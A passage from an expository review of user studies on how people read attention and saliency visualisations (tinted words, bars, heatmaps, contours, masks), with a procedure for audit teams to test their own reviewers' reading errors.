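The choice of reference word may have caused some of this. The researchers generated 10,001 random combinations of word and sentence properties and picked the one with the median predicted rating for a medium tint. This was a word of 24.6 characters in a sentence of about four words. They had excluded words of 20 or more characters before fitting the model, so every correction depended on a prediction for a word longer than any the model was fitted to. A more ordinary reference word might do better, although nobody has tried one.

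Even a successful correction could give two words with the same score different tints, so a colour scale next to the text would no longer be accurate. Bars avoid this problem, and the evidence for their main benefit is clearer. They are the better remedy for short texts, provided the reviewer knows that a bar will still seem more important when it is the tallest in its sentence than when the sentence has taller ones.

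### Colours on neighbouring words

In "headquartered in New York", a reader may well see "New York" as one thing, although the display scores each word separately. Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" appears. They showed 150 Wikipedia sentences to 100 crowdworkers, using the same question and scale as before. Of the crowdworkers, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores for BART-large, a 2020 language model that served as the fact checker.

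The researchers added the difference in colour between the rated word and each of its neighbours to the statistical model. They also separated phrases from unrelated pairs of words, counting two words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, like "ice hockey" or "Air Force".

When the scores were random, crowdworkers' ratings of a word shifted towards the colour of the word to its left if both belonged to the same phrase. If "York" had a medium tint, for example, a dark "New" made it seem more important and a pale "New" made it seem less important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word next to a dark, unrelated one seemed less important than its tint suggested. The word to the right in the same phrase had no significant effect.

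With SHAP scores, only the right-hand neighbour in a phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the ratings of pale words towards its own colour and pushed those of medium words away from it. None of the three effects found with random scores was significant with SHAP. Jacovi and colleagues describe the two experiments as agreeing that the side, the phrase and the strength of the colour all matter, which is fair as a general statement. They suspect the results differ because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants, which may have contributed.

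Neighbouring colours can shift a rating, but no one can yet predict the direction of the shift on a given display. The shifts also seem modest, since the evidence for them was much weaker than the evidence for word length. The paper calls the study a "proof of existence", which seems fair.

To explain the two directions, they draw on psychological research in which people who look at a whole tend to blend its parts, while people who look at details tend to exaggerate the differences between them. A phrase may encourage people to look at the whole, and unrelated words may encourage them to look at the details. This is a conjecture, but the exaggeration matches what Corbett and Anthony found with grey circles when people knew which circle to judge.

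Language models often split a long word into several tokens, and an attention display may colour each piece separately, a case neither study covered. The pieces of one word belong together even more closely than "New" and "York", so a dark first piece might well make the rest of the word look important. A tool could avoid this by adding up the weights of the pieces and colouring the whole word once, but readers would then no longer see the individual weights the model computed.

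### Later work

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments between 2024 and October 2026. In his thesis, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, Schuff (2024) brings both papers together in a section called "Heatmaps Considered Harmful". That section title overstates the evidence, because colour strength was still the main influence on every set of ratings.

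Some designers know about the problem and accept it. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) presents a tool that marks important words in shades of yellow. Its designers say they do not correct for word length, but they sensibly let users turn the highlighting off for close reading.

In the closest experiment since then, *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) asked 114 people whether they agreed that a sentence was racist or misogynistic. Each person judged 20 sentences twice, first without and then with scores from integrated gradients. One group saw coloured words, another saw a list of the words with the highest total scores in the training data, and a third saw both. None of the displays significantly changed people's ratings. This doesn't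 contradict the earlier findings, because these participants were judging the sentence and could ignore the colours, whereas Schuff and colleagues asked about the model and gave people little other information.

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) describes a task that has a right answer. Crowdworkers see only the highest-scoring words and guess which category the text belongs to. Their accuracy measures how informative those words are, but it can't show whether people read colours correctly, because the words are chosen for them in advance.

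### Laypeople, short sentences and a scale without right answers

All these ratings come from crowdworkers and other laypeople who had no training with the displays. A professional reviewer might learn to ignore word length after a few hundred displays. The English reviews had at most 11 tokens, counting punctuation, while an application letter has hundreds. Effects that depend on the surrounding words could be stronger or weaker in a text that long.

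The wording of the question is a more serious difficulty, because participants had to rate how important a word was to the model, not how dark it looked. The participant who gave a red full stop a 3 may have seen the red clearly but doubted that a full stop could matter. That doubt was reasonable, since the colours were random and the model didn't exist. The effects of sentiment and grammatical role may therefore come more from errors of inference than from misreading the colours.

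Unlike the other effects, the effect of word length disappeared when the same scores were shown as bars. If people had simply believed that long words matter more to a model, the effect would have remained. The more likely cause is that longer words have a larger coloured area, which makes word length the clearest case of a true reading error in these studies.

The studies don't give an error rate, because the rating scale has no right answers. An audit team would have to measure for itself how often its reviewers pick the wrong word as the most heavily weighted.

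### How an audit team can test its own reviewers

A team can adapt the design to its own tool, texts and staff, and add questions that have right answers. Schuff et al. and Jacovi et al. have published their data and analysis code. The procedure below follows their design except where attention weights require a change.

1. Collect texts of the kind that the reviewers normally see and compute the real attention weights. Then shuffle the weights among the words of each text, with a new shuffle for every reviewer. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would not work here, because attention weights sum to 1 and most of them are small. Shuffling keeps the usual mix of dark and pale words but breaks the link between a word's colour and its meaning.

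2. Decide which distortions would matter for the audit and plant matched cases. To test for word length, give "she" in one text and "maternity" in another exactly the same weight, and adjust the other words so that both displays look alike. Use many such pairs with different words and tints. For other distortions, vary the length of the text or the colour of the neighbouring words in the same way.

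3. Ask about the display as well as the model. "Which of these two words has the larger weight?" gives an error rate, and "What is the weight of this word, from 0 to 1?" gives a reading error in units of weight. Adding the original question about importance on a scale from 1 to 7 shows what reviewers conclude from the picture. If they report the weight correctly but give a low importance rating, the problem is not their eyesight.

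4. Show the displays in random order, include a few trap questions, and record the position and time of each answer. The positions make it possible to check for drift. If answers settle down after the first 30 displays, for example, new reviewers should practise on about that many before they start real work.

5. Calculate one difference per reviewer and then average over reviewers.

Suppose that eight reviewers estimate the weights of long and short words whose true weights are equal. On average, each reviewer rates the long words higher, by 0.02, 0.06, 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.06 respectively (invented values). The mean difference is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.07. Whether a bias of this size matters depends on the audit. It could easily make a long word with a weight of 0.10 seem to outweigh a short word with a weight of 0.13, but not one with a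 weight of 0.6.

Averaging within each reviewer first is important because answers from the same person resemble each other. If eight people answer 50 questions each, a test that treats the 400 answers as independent will make the result look far too certain. Schuff and colleagues' model accounts for this with a participant term, and a larger team could use their code to examine many factors at once. A small team with matched pairs can manage with a spreadsheet.

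The number of reviewers limits how small an effect a team can detect. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues calculated that they needed 38 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 150 people per group. Few audit teams have that many, so every reviewer should see every version of the display, with the order varied between reviewers, as in the third study of 2022. The team can then compare each person's results across versions. The results describe only that team, which is enough for an audit.

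A team that compares coloured words with bars should test the difference between the two displays directly, rather than only checking whether a distortion is significant with each one. In the third study, the drift over time was significant with bars but not with plain colours, yet the two curves did not differ significantly.

The team should also repeat the number questions with the real, unshuffled weights, because the effects of neighbouring words changed when Jacovi and colleagues moved from random scores to SHAP. The team can still check answers against the weights on file, but with real weights it can't separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of its meaning.

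Reviewers should know that they are taking part in a test, and the artificial displays must stay out of the audit files. But if reviewers learn in advance that the weights are shuffled, the question about importance to the model no longer makes sense to them. The team can explain the shuffling afterwards, or ask only about the numbers, since knowing about the shuffling beforehand has little effect on those answers.

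If the test reveals a distortion and the team changes the display, the team should repeat the test on new texts with all the original questions, including those that showed no distortion. The corrected colours of 2022 flattened one curve but introduced new distortions, which the researchers found only because they measured the other curves again.

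## Whether attention highlighting helps people classify texts

The crowdworkers in the previous experiments only rated colours, which did not come from attention weights. In other studies, people classified texts using real attention displays, which is closer to how people would use such displays at work. The researchers measured how accurately and quickly people classified the texts, or asked them what they thought of the display. Results on these measures can be good even if people misread the weights.

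### Doctors who rated colour above bars

In evidence-based medicine, doctors sort research articles by study design, because a systematic review of many studies carries more weight than most single studies. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo and colleagues built a browser extension for Epistemonikos, a platform doctors use for this work. The extension showed an article's abstract, the category a model predicted and the model's probability for that category. It could also show attention weights as a tint behind each word, as darker or lighter text, or as a horizontal bar under each word. A control condition had no highlighting.

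The researchers trained XLNet, a transformer from 2019, on 399,737 articles. They averaged the attention weights from its last layer across heads, so the display could hide differences between heads.

Five medical experts from different specialties each sorted 200 articles. After each article, they rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words and of the predicted probability from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, highlighting received an average rating of 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. For articles that summarise a broad field, it received 2.32 with background colour, 2.12 with darker text and 1.57 with bars. Bars also had the lowest average rating for randomised and non-randomised trials.

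The doctors liked colour better than bars, but they did not find either very helpful. They rated the predicted probability above 4 on average, whichever display came with it. The highlighting may have had little to add, because XLNet was right about almost every article and the doctors could see its answer. Someone who reads "systematic review, 98%" above an abstract can check it in seconds without highlighting.

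The doctors also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Lower scores are better for everything in the table except performance, which is the doctors' own rating of how well they did.

| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No highlighting | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker text | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
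| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for mental demand and effort, but the doctors felt least frustrated and most successful with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the doctors were used to the normal Epistemonikos page. The scores are too uncertain to support much of an explanation. If each doctor filled in the questionnaire once per display, one doctor changing an answer by 50 points would move the average by 10, nearly the whole gap in mental demand between background colour and bars.

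The helpfulness ratings have a similar problem. The many ratings came from only five people, and the analysis the paper describes has no term for differences between participants. One or two doctors with a strong dislike of bars could have produced much of the result. In a later phase, the doctors could choose their own display or turn the highlighting off. Their choices would have been a good test of preference, but the paper doesn't report them.

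The paper also doesn't report how accurately or quickly the doctors sorted the articles with each display, so it can't show whether highlighting helped them. No one asked the doctors which words had the largest weights. Carvallo and colleagues cite earlier literature on charts for their claim that bar length is the most accurate encoding. The advantage of bars over colour is probably small here, judging by Lee and colleagues' results for length and saturation, because bars under the words of a sentence don't share a baseline.

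The accuracy advantage of bars over colour may shrink in running text. In Schuff and colleagues' study, upright bars in a separate strip removed the effect of word length, but horizontal bars under the words might bring it back. If every bar uses the same scale, a bar as wide as "she" covers only a third of "maternity" and may look smaller there. If a full bar is instead as wide as its word, the same weight gets a longer bar under a longer word. The doctors may therefore have lost very little accuracy by preferring colour.

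### Attention compared with random shading

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, measured speed and accuracy, which the doctors' study did not. Each of their 100 participants, all employees of one data science consulting firm, sorted 100 texts on a computer by pressing one of two keys. Some decided whether a film review was positive or negative, while others decided whether a text was about a horror film or a comedy, or about an action film or a drama.

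The words had blue backgrounds of different strengths. For each text, the software randomly chose attention, LIME, SHAP or random numbers as the source of the shading. The attention weights came from DistilBERT, a 2019 transformer, and measured how much its classification token drew on each word. Bhan and colleagues again used the last layer and averaged over heads. They set negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero so that all four displays looked alike.

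The table gives the average accuracy and response time per text. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two genre tasks was experiment 2 and which was experiment 3, so the table lists them by experiment number.

| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive or negative review | 96.1%, 10.52 s | 96.4%, 10.83 s | 95.4%, 10.74 s | 95.2%, 11.21 s |
| Film genre, experiment 2 | 80.9%, 9.13 s | 79.1%, 8.72 s | 80.4%, 8.74 s | 79.9%, 8.79 s |
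| Film genre, experiment 3 | 85.9%, 10.85 s | 84.9%, 11.25 s | 80.0%, 11.66 s | 83.0%, 12.28 s |

People sorted reviews about 6% faster with attention shading than with random shading, and sorted the texts in experiment 3 about 12% faster. Both differences were statistically significant. In experiment 2, attention shading was the slowest of the four conditions. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which could detect an improvement but not a slowdown.

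Bhan and colleagues also say that attention significantly improved accuracy, but they report significance tests only for response times. The differences in accuracy are small. The largest gap between attention and random shading was 2.9 points. According to the paper's description of the method, 25 people took part in each genre experiment, which would give about 625 answers per type of shading, few enough that this gap could easily be due to chance. The results section gives twice as many participants, which would make chance a less likely explanation. The safest conclusion is that attention helped people about as much as LIME and SHAP did, and sometimes made them slightly faster than random shading did.

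Comparing attention with random colours tests whether it matters which words are blue. But without a condition that had no shading, nobody can tell whether attention helped people or random colours distracted them. Someone who sees "the" in dark blue may stop to wonder why, and take half a second longer than they would with plain text.

The researchers also used only texts that the model had classified correctly, so the words highlighted in blue by attention, LIME and SHAP always came with a correct prediction. Reviewers can't count on the model being correct. The researchers report that attention was most useful when the model was confident, and that people answered faster on such texts. However, texts that are easy for a model are often easy for people too, even without highlighting. The finding about speed is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper's table of average regression coefficients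 shows faster answers for confident predictions only in the review task.

### Highlights that show a direction

Attention highlighting did worse in an earlier experiment with a harder task. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, whose writers had never stayed at the hotel. The display highlighted the ten most important words in each review. For one group, these were the words with the largest attention weights in BERT's last layer, averaged over its 12 heads. Another group saw words that LIME picked for the same model, and a third saw words from a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier that gives each word a fixed weight. Half of the 480 participants had a short training session first.

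People were most accurate with the words from the simple classifier, less accurate with LIME and least accurate with attention. All of these differences were significant, and they held with and without training.

The displays differed in colour as well as in which words they highlighted. LIME and the simple classifier gave each word a direction, so the researchers could colour words red if the model associated them with fake reviews and green if it associated them with genuine ones. Attention weights have no direction, so all the words highlighted using them were blue. Lai and colleagues tested the effect of direction in a separate experiment, in which everyone had training and all highlights came from the simple classifier. Blue highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text (p = 0.67), while red and green ones raised it from about 60% to about 70%.

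Attention highlighting doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a label, which probably explains much of attention's poor result, although BERT's attention also picked different words. The same omission may explain why Bhan and colleagues found attention about as useful as LIME and SHAP, since they showed all of them in a single colour.

Participants could have gained the extra 10 points just by counting colours, because a review full of red words meant the model had classified it as fake, and the model was right 86% of the time. Consistent with this, showing the model's prediction next to the red and green words brought no further significant gain.

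### Large words that readers took for loud ones

The studies described so far used colour for all or most of their displays. Kim and Yacef (2021), in *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations*, instead showed attention weights by making words larger and darker. They wanted to help people recognise emotions in a written conversation. Their 104 participants, all university students, read three turns of a conversation between two actors and guessed whether the last speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral.

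Each student answered 15 questions, three for each of five versions of the material. Three of the versions were the original video, a plain transcript, and a transcript with symbols that linguists write by hand to mark pauses, pitch and volume. The other two were automatic transcripts that also described details in words, such as a smile or a delay before an answer. These two had the same wording, but in one the size and darkness of the words followed the attention weights of a model trained to recognise the four emotions. Five groups of students saw the questions in different versions, so every question appeared in all five and no version had easier questions.

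The model was a hierarchical attention network, a 2016 design. It has one set of attention weights for the words in a turn and another for the turns in a conversation, so Kim and Yacef didn't have to average over heads or layers.

| Version | Emotions guessed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Video | 76.1% |
| Automatic transcript | 67.3% |
| Automatic transcript with attention | 65.7% |
| Transcript with linguists' symbols | 65.2% |
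| Plain transcript | 61.7% |

Adding attention did not help, but there is no good evidence that it did harm. Kim and Yacef did not test the difference between the automatic transcripts with and without attention. That difference was 1.6 points, while the standard errors in their comparisons with the plain transcript were about 4 points. The students more clearly preferred the automatic transcript without attention, rating its usability 68.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 58.6 for the version with attention.

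Kim and Yacef call the display "a bad design" and say it failed because changes in size and darkness disrupted the flow of reading and because some students thought large words were meant to be loud. That misreading matters more when judging emotion than it would when judging a film review, because loudness is a clue to emotion. If "fine" appears in large type, a reader may imagine someone shouting it and choose "angry", even if the model gave the word a large weight for another reason.

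The students' comments support this explanation. One found the display harder to use because large or bold words normally show emphasis in speech. Others complained that the model had enlarged words with no emotional content, but that problem comes from the weights and would also occur with bars or tints. Kim and Yacef tested only one way of drawing the weights, so the experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from the type size. They suggest trying darker words without enlarging them.

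### Why people may prefer a less exact display

Carvallo and colleagues collected opinions, Bhan and colleagues measured task accuracy and speed, and Kim and Yacef measured task accuracy and usability. None of these experiments measured how accurately people read the highlighting.

The doctors' preference for colour is reasonable if they wanted to find a few useful words. Suppose that "randomly" has a weight of 0.30 in an abstract and no other word has more than 0.05 (invented values). A doctor who misreads its tint as 0.20 still looks at the right word and may well conclude that the article reports a randomised trial. Bars add a mark under every word, even the many that don't matter. A tint also looks like highlighter ink, which most readers already know.

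Readers' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a display when the task requires the attention values. A reviewer who compares the weight on "she" in two applications has to notice a difference between two tints, perhaps on different pages. The doctors never had to do this, so their ratings are weak evidence of which display would suit the reviewer.

People may even like a display because they misread it. One of Kim and Yacef's students praised the version with attention because it "visually relays more information about relative pitch and volume", although it contained no such information. This misreading would have raised the display's usability score.

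In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 271 crowdworkers chose which of three news articles matched a summary. They all saw a language model's similarity score for each article, and one group also saw words coloured according to SHAP to show what had raised or lowered the score. On hard questions, where all three articles covered similar events, this group was correct 35.2% of the time, compared with 46.6% for people without highlights. Most of the SHAP group still said the highlights were helpful.

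The highlights showed SHAP scores rather than attention weights, but the cause could easily affect an attention display too. On the hard questions, the article with the highest similarity score was the right one only a third of the time, so the colours explained a score that was usually misleading. In one example, about a volcanic eruption, SHAP did not visibly mark the crucial detail that rivers had risen, so participants could have read every colour correctly and still missed it. Participants with highlights also answered faster than those without. Faster answers therefore show a benefit only if accuracy holds up, as it did when Bhan and colleagues found shorter response times with attention.

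### Sorting texts well without reading the weights

People can also do the task well with almost no help from the display. When the shading was random, Bhan and colleagues' participants still classified 95.2% of the film reviews correctly, because they could read the reviews. No display could have added more than 4.8 percentage points. Lai and colleagues point out that people need little help with tasks of this kind, and they chose fake reviews because people find them hard to detect. Tests of whether a display helps should start with a task that people often fail without it.

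Highlighting can also save time by showing people where to read, even if they ignore how strong the colours are. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier study in which automatically highlighting relevant paragraphs helped people annotate privacy policies faster, with no change in accuracy. Each paragraph was either highlighted or not, so there were no weights to misread. An attention display may work similarly for someone who only looks for the darkest words.

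The more serious problem for an audit is that a display can help people sort texts and still be poor for checking the model. Bhan and colleagues count an explanation as good if it makes people faster and more accurate, which happens when the highlighted words fit the right answer. Suppose a model sorts job applications partly by the word "she". Strongly highlighting "she" will not help anyone judge the applicant's skills, and may slow them down. A less faithful display that highlights "managed a team" instead would do better in such an experiment, but it would hide the model's reliance on "she", which the reviewer needs to find.

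Experiments for reviewers should therefore ask people about the model, for instance by having them predict its output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) did this with fake hotel reviews. Participants guessed how a classifier would label each review and then saw an explanation, so they could learn how the classifier worked. For a BERT classifier, the explanations included LIME and integrated gradients, and none of them made people better at predicting its output. An attention display that helps someone sort reviews a second faster has not yet been shown to help them predict what the model will do.

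## How people judge heatmaps, contours and masks laid over images

Vision-language models take images as well as text and answer in words. They cut an image into small patches and turn the patches into tokens, so a tool can colour each part of the image by its attention weight. Viewers usually want to know whether the coloured region fits the object the model should have used. Their answer depends on where the region seems to end, and the designer's settings can move that edge.

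Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how people judge saliency maps laid over images. The maps explained labels from ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. They were made with GradCAM, which uses the gradients of a label's score, not attention, to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to that label. GradCAM maps are coarse, so the highlighted regions look like soft blobs rather than sharp outlines.

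### One map, nine pictures

Zhao and colleagues scaled the importance scores in each map to run from 0 to 1 and drew them in three ways. A mask shows the parts of the image with scores above a threshold and hides the rest. Contours join points with equal scores, like the height lines on a hiking map. Each contour picture had five levels, evenly spaced from a chosen minimum to the highest score. A heatmap colours every pixel, from dark through red to yellow, and has a lower and an upper colour limit. Scores below the lower limit get the darkest colour and scores above the upper limit get the brightest. For scores in between,

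position on the colour scale = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The table shows what happens to three points in the same map under different settings (invented values).

| Setting | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap, limits 0 and 1 | 20% of the scale | 50% | 80% |
| Heatmap, limits 0.4 and 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Heatmap, limits 0 and 0.5 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
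| Mask, threshold 0.1 | visible | visible | visible |
| Mask, threshold 0.6 | hidden | hidden | visible |

With limits of 0 and 0.5, nobody could tell the second point from the third, although their scores differ by 0.3. With limits of 0.4 and 0.9, the first point seems to have no importance.

Each of the 90 participants saw only one type of picture, with 30 people per type. In each of 60 trials, they saw a photograph with the object outlined and a 3 by 3 grid of pictures, all drawn from the same map with different settings. The settings covered the whole range and were placed randomly in the grid. Participants selected every picture they thought captured the object faithfully, or none if they thought none did. The main measure was the number of pictures they accepted, from 0 to 9.

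In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed participants one picture at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. Showing the maps in a grid gave participants some context and let them compare settings, which a reviewer looking at a single picture can't do.

### Measuring the match

Zhao and colleagues measured how well a map matched an object using intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the combined area. If the object and the highlighted region each cover 50 squares of a grid and share 25, their combined area is 50 + 50 − 25 = 75 squares, so the IoU is 25/75, or 0.33. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The calculation needs a region with a definite edge, so the researchers set the edge midway between each map's lowest and highest score.

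Two different mistakes can have the same IoU. If an object fills 50 squares, a region of 250 squares that contains all of it scores 0.2 (50/250), and so does a region of 10 squares inside it (10/50). Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the object the region covered and how much of the region lay on the object. They counted a map as covering too much if the region covered at least 75% of the object but no more than 25% of the region lay on it. They counted a map as covering too little if the region covered no more than 25% of the object but at least 75% of the region lay on it. In maps with a partial match, both shares were between 35% and 65%. Each participant judged 20 maps of each kind.

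Under these definitions, the IoU is below about 0.48 for partial matches and at most 0.25 for the rest, so none of the maps fitted its object well. The researchers chose doubtful cases because they expected people to agree about clear ones however the maps were drawn. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much the way a map is drawn matters for an ordinary mix of good and bad maps.

### Which pictures people accepted

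As the match, measured by IoU, improved, approval rose faster for contours and heatmaps than for masks. The slopes were 8.53 accepted pictures per unit of IoU for contours, 7.96 for heatmaps and 4.36 for masks. No map came close to an IoU of 1. If IoU rose from 0.1 to 0.4, people would accept about 2.6 more contour pictures, 2.4 more heatmaps or 1.3 more masks out of nine. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly.

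Zhao and colleagues found no significant main effect of visual encoding, only a significant interaction between encoding and IoU. This fits their expectation that people reject a very poor match however it is drawn. Their list of findings includes a significant effect of visual encoding, which is a broader claim than their analysis supports.

One map of a polar bear illustrates the difference. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine, while one who saw masks accepted three. In the heatmaps, the bear's waist was dark and the area around the bear was dimly coloured, and the participant seems to have overlooked both. The masks showed the upper and lower body as separate pieces.

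The researchers conclude that people use the finer gradations in heatmaps and contours to discount unimportant areas. That is plausible, but the nine settings may also have favoured contours. A mask with a low threshold covers a large region and doesn't show where the scores are highest. Contours with an equally low minimum still have bright lines around the peak, so more of the nine contour pictures would remain usable. Higher approval also doesn't mean greater accuracy, because a strict viewer could reasonably have rejected most of these maps.

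People were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 pictures out of nine when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that people forgive a poor match as long as the map covers the object.

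The instructions may have encouraged this leniency. Their three criteria were that the highlighted region covered most of the object, was mostly limited to it and covered its most characteristic parts. A region that is far too large fails only the second. In some of the accepted pictures, the region may also have fitted the object well, because raising the threshold shrinks a region that is too large.

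If reviewers are equally lenient, they could miss a serious fault. When a map highlights a boat and the water around it, the classifier may be recognising boats by the water. A reviewer who accepts the map because it highlights the boat has overlooked the highlighted water, which is the evidence of this fault.

### Spread of scores, object shape and workload

Approval also depended on how the scores were distributed. Zhao and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when most pixels have similar scores, as with a single bright spot on a dark background, and high when the scores are spread over many levels. Entropy is about 0.47 bits if 90% of the pixels are at one level and 10% at another, and 2 bits if the pixels are spread evenly over four levels.

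The effect was strongest for maps that covered too much. A participant accepted six of nine heatmaps for a simple map of a bird, but only two were accepted for a map that spread complicated patches of colour over and around a rose hip. Across all the maps, the effect of entropy on the number of accepted pictures was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A separate analysis of individual choices found that entropy had a clear negative effect for masks and contours. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, entropy did not affect one encoding significantly more than another.

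The researchers also expected complicated object outlines to make the judgement harder. The shape of the object did not change the effect of the encoding. People accepted slightly more pictures when the shapes were complicated, and the researchers don't explain why.

On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, people rated mental effort at an average of 5.60 for contours and 4.97 for heatmaps. This is weak evidence that contours take more mental effort, because each average has a margin of about 0.47, so the ranges overlap, and different people used the two displays. Contours leave more of the photograph visible, which may justify a little extra effort when the viewer needs to see details under the map.

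### How the colour limits changed people's answers

Zhao and colleagues also analysed which of the nine settings people chose. People preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the visible region, when a map covered too much, and lower ones when it covered too little. Contours remained acceptable at higher settings than masks did.

The lower colour limit had the most effect on how people judged heatmaps. Raising it turns weak scores dark, so the highlighted region looks smaller and more sharply focused. Widening or narrowing the limits around the same midpoint made little difference. People approved of limits of 0 and 1 about as much as limits such as 0.3 and 0.7. This is mildly reassuring, since many tools show the full range by default.

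The researchers built a prototype in which a designer moves a slider to change the settings and sees how likely people are to accept the resulting picture. In one example, a map covered both a microphone and the hand holding it, and predicted acceptance stayed low at every setting. The prototype does not recommend a best setting, which is sensible because a designer who chose settings only by predicted acceptance could hide the hand, and with it a sign of what the model relied on.

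These results all concern how well a picture seems to fit an object. Zhao and colleagues calculated one IoU per map, not one for each of the nine pictures, so their analysis doesn't measure reading error. They also didn't ask participants what the classifier would do, so a different experiment is needed to find out whether image attention helps people predict a model's errors. The participants were 41 college students and 49 people with degrees recruited online, and the researchers note that AI specialists might judge the maps differently.

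A review of 68 user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that 57% used GradCAM, but the pictures ranged from heatmaps to blurred images, outlines and boxes. Two studies may therefore get different results because they displayed similar scores differently.

### Attention maps for vision-language models

In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) combine a model's attention to an image across all heads and layers and place the result on the grid of image patches, with a separate map for each token of the answer. If the model reads a value from a bar chart, for instance, a viewer can check whether it attended to the right bar.

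Hutchinson and colleagues evaluated the maps with a deletion test, in which researchers remove the regions that a map marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a different kind of map, describes one such test. The researchers divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight with the highest scores and asked the model the same question again. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the full image, and repeated the test with eight random cells for comparison.

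They tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a 2025 model, using attention from the layer that had performed best in a separate check. On questions about text in photographs, deleting the cells with the most attention changed 18.8% of the answers, while deleting random cells changed 8.2%. On questions about objects and their relations, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%, so attention did no better than random selection. These results don't directly apply to Hutchinson and colleagues' method, which combines all layers, but they suggest that an attention map should be tested on the kind of question people will use it for.

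This kind of deletion test cannot help a designer choose colour limits, because it uses only the order of the cells. The same map might show faint colour over a whole chart when the lower limit is 0, but a single bright bar when it is 0.6. Both heatmaps would get the same deletion score, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that people would judge them differently. A mask of the eight deleted cells would at least show exactly which region the researchers tested.

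In their abstract, Hutchinson and colleagues name the deletion test as the evaluation and mention no test with human readers. Some related papers involve people, but for another purpose. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded the eye movements of 49 students looking at 200 photographs. Such recordings can show whether a model attends to the same places as people, but not whether people can read a map of the model's attention.

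In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) multiply attention by gradients to make heatmaps of charts. They used a rainbow scale from dark blue to red because it is the norm for saliency maps, though they acknowledge that such scales are controversial. When they compared two ways of scaling the attention scores, a sigmoid function highlighted a wider area than softmax did. They mostly used softmax because the wider maps looked noisy on charts. A viewer who saw only one version could easily conclude that the model had attended broadly or narrowly, when much of the difference came from the scaling.

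Attention weights on image patches are often tiny, so a tool has to stretch the colour scale, which has the same drawback as it does for tinted words. If the tool stretches each map separately, weights from 0.001 to 0.002 get the same range of colours as weights from 0.001 to 0.2, and a nearly even spread of attention looks like a strong preference. An attention sink can have the opposite effect and leave all the other patches dark.

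Printing the colour limits next to the map would let viewers notice both problems, and maps that people compare should share limits. Viewers should also be able to move the lower limit, since it affected approval most in Zhao and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have tested these measures on attention maps. An audit team could start by showing reviewers the same maps twice, some days apart, with a different lower limit each time, and counting how often their verdicts change.

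## Whether an attention map helps people tell when a model is wrong

Reviewers often look at an attention map to decide whether to believe a particular answer. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested whether such maps help in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. They built a transformer that answered questions about photographs. They then showed people a photograph and a question, and asked them to predict whether the system would answer correctly. Some people also saw the system's attention laid over the photograph. Everyone could earn a bonus for accurate predictions.

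People without a map predicted correctly 57.18% of the time, and people with a map 56.87%. The two groups made 3,300 and 3,000 predictions, so a gap of 0.31 points could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply that the system was right on about 54% of the questions, so neither group did much better than someone who always predicted that it would be right.

### Right place, wrong answer

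In one example, a system was shown a photograph of a dump truck and asked, "What kind of truck is this?" The attention map highlighted the truck, but the system answered "pickup". A viewer who read the map correctly would see that the system drew on the right part of the photograph and would probably expect a right answer, even though a system can locate a truck without recognising what kind it is.

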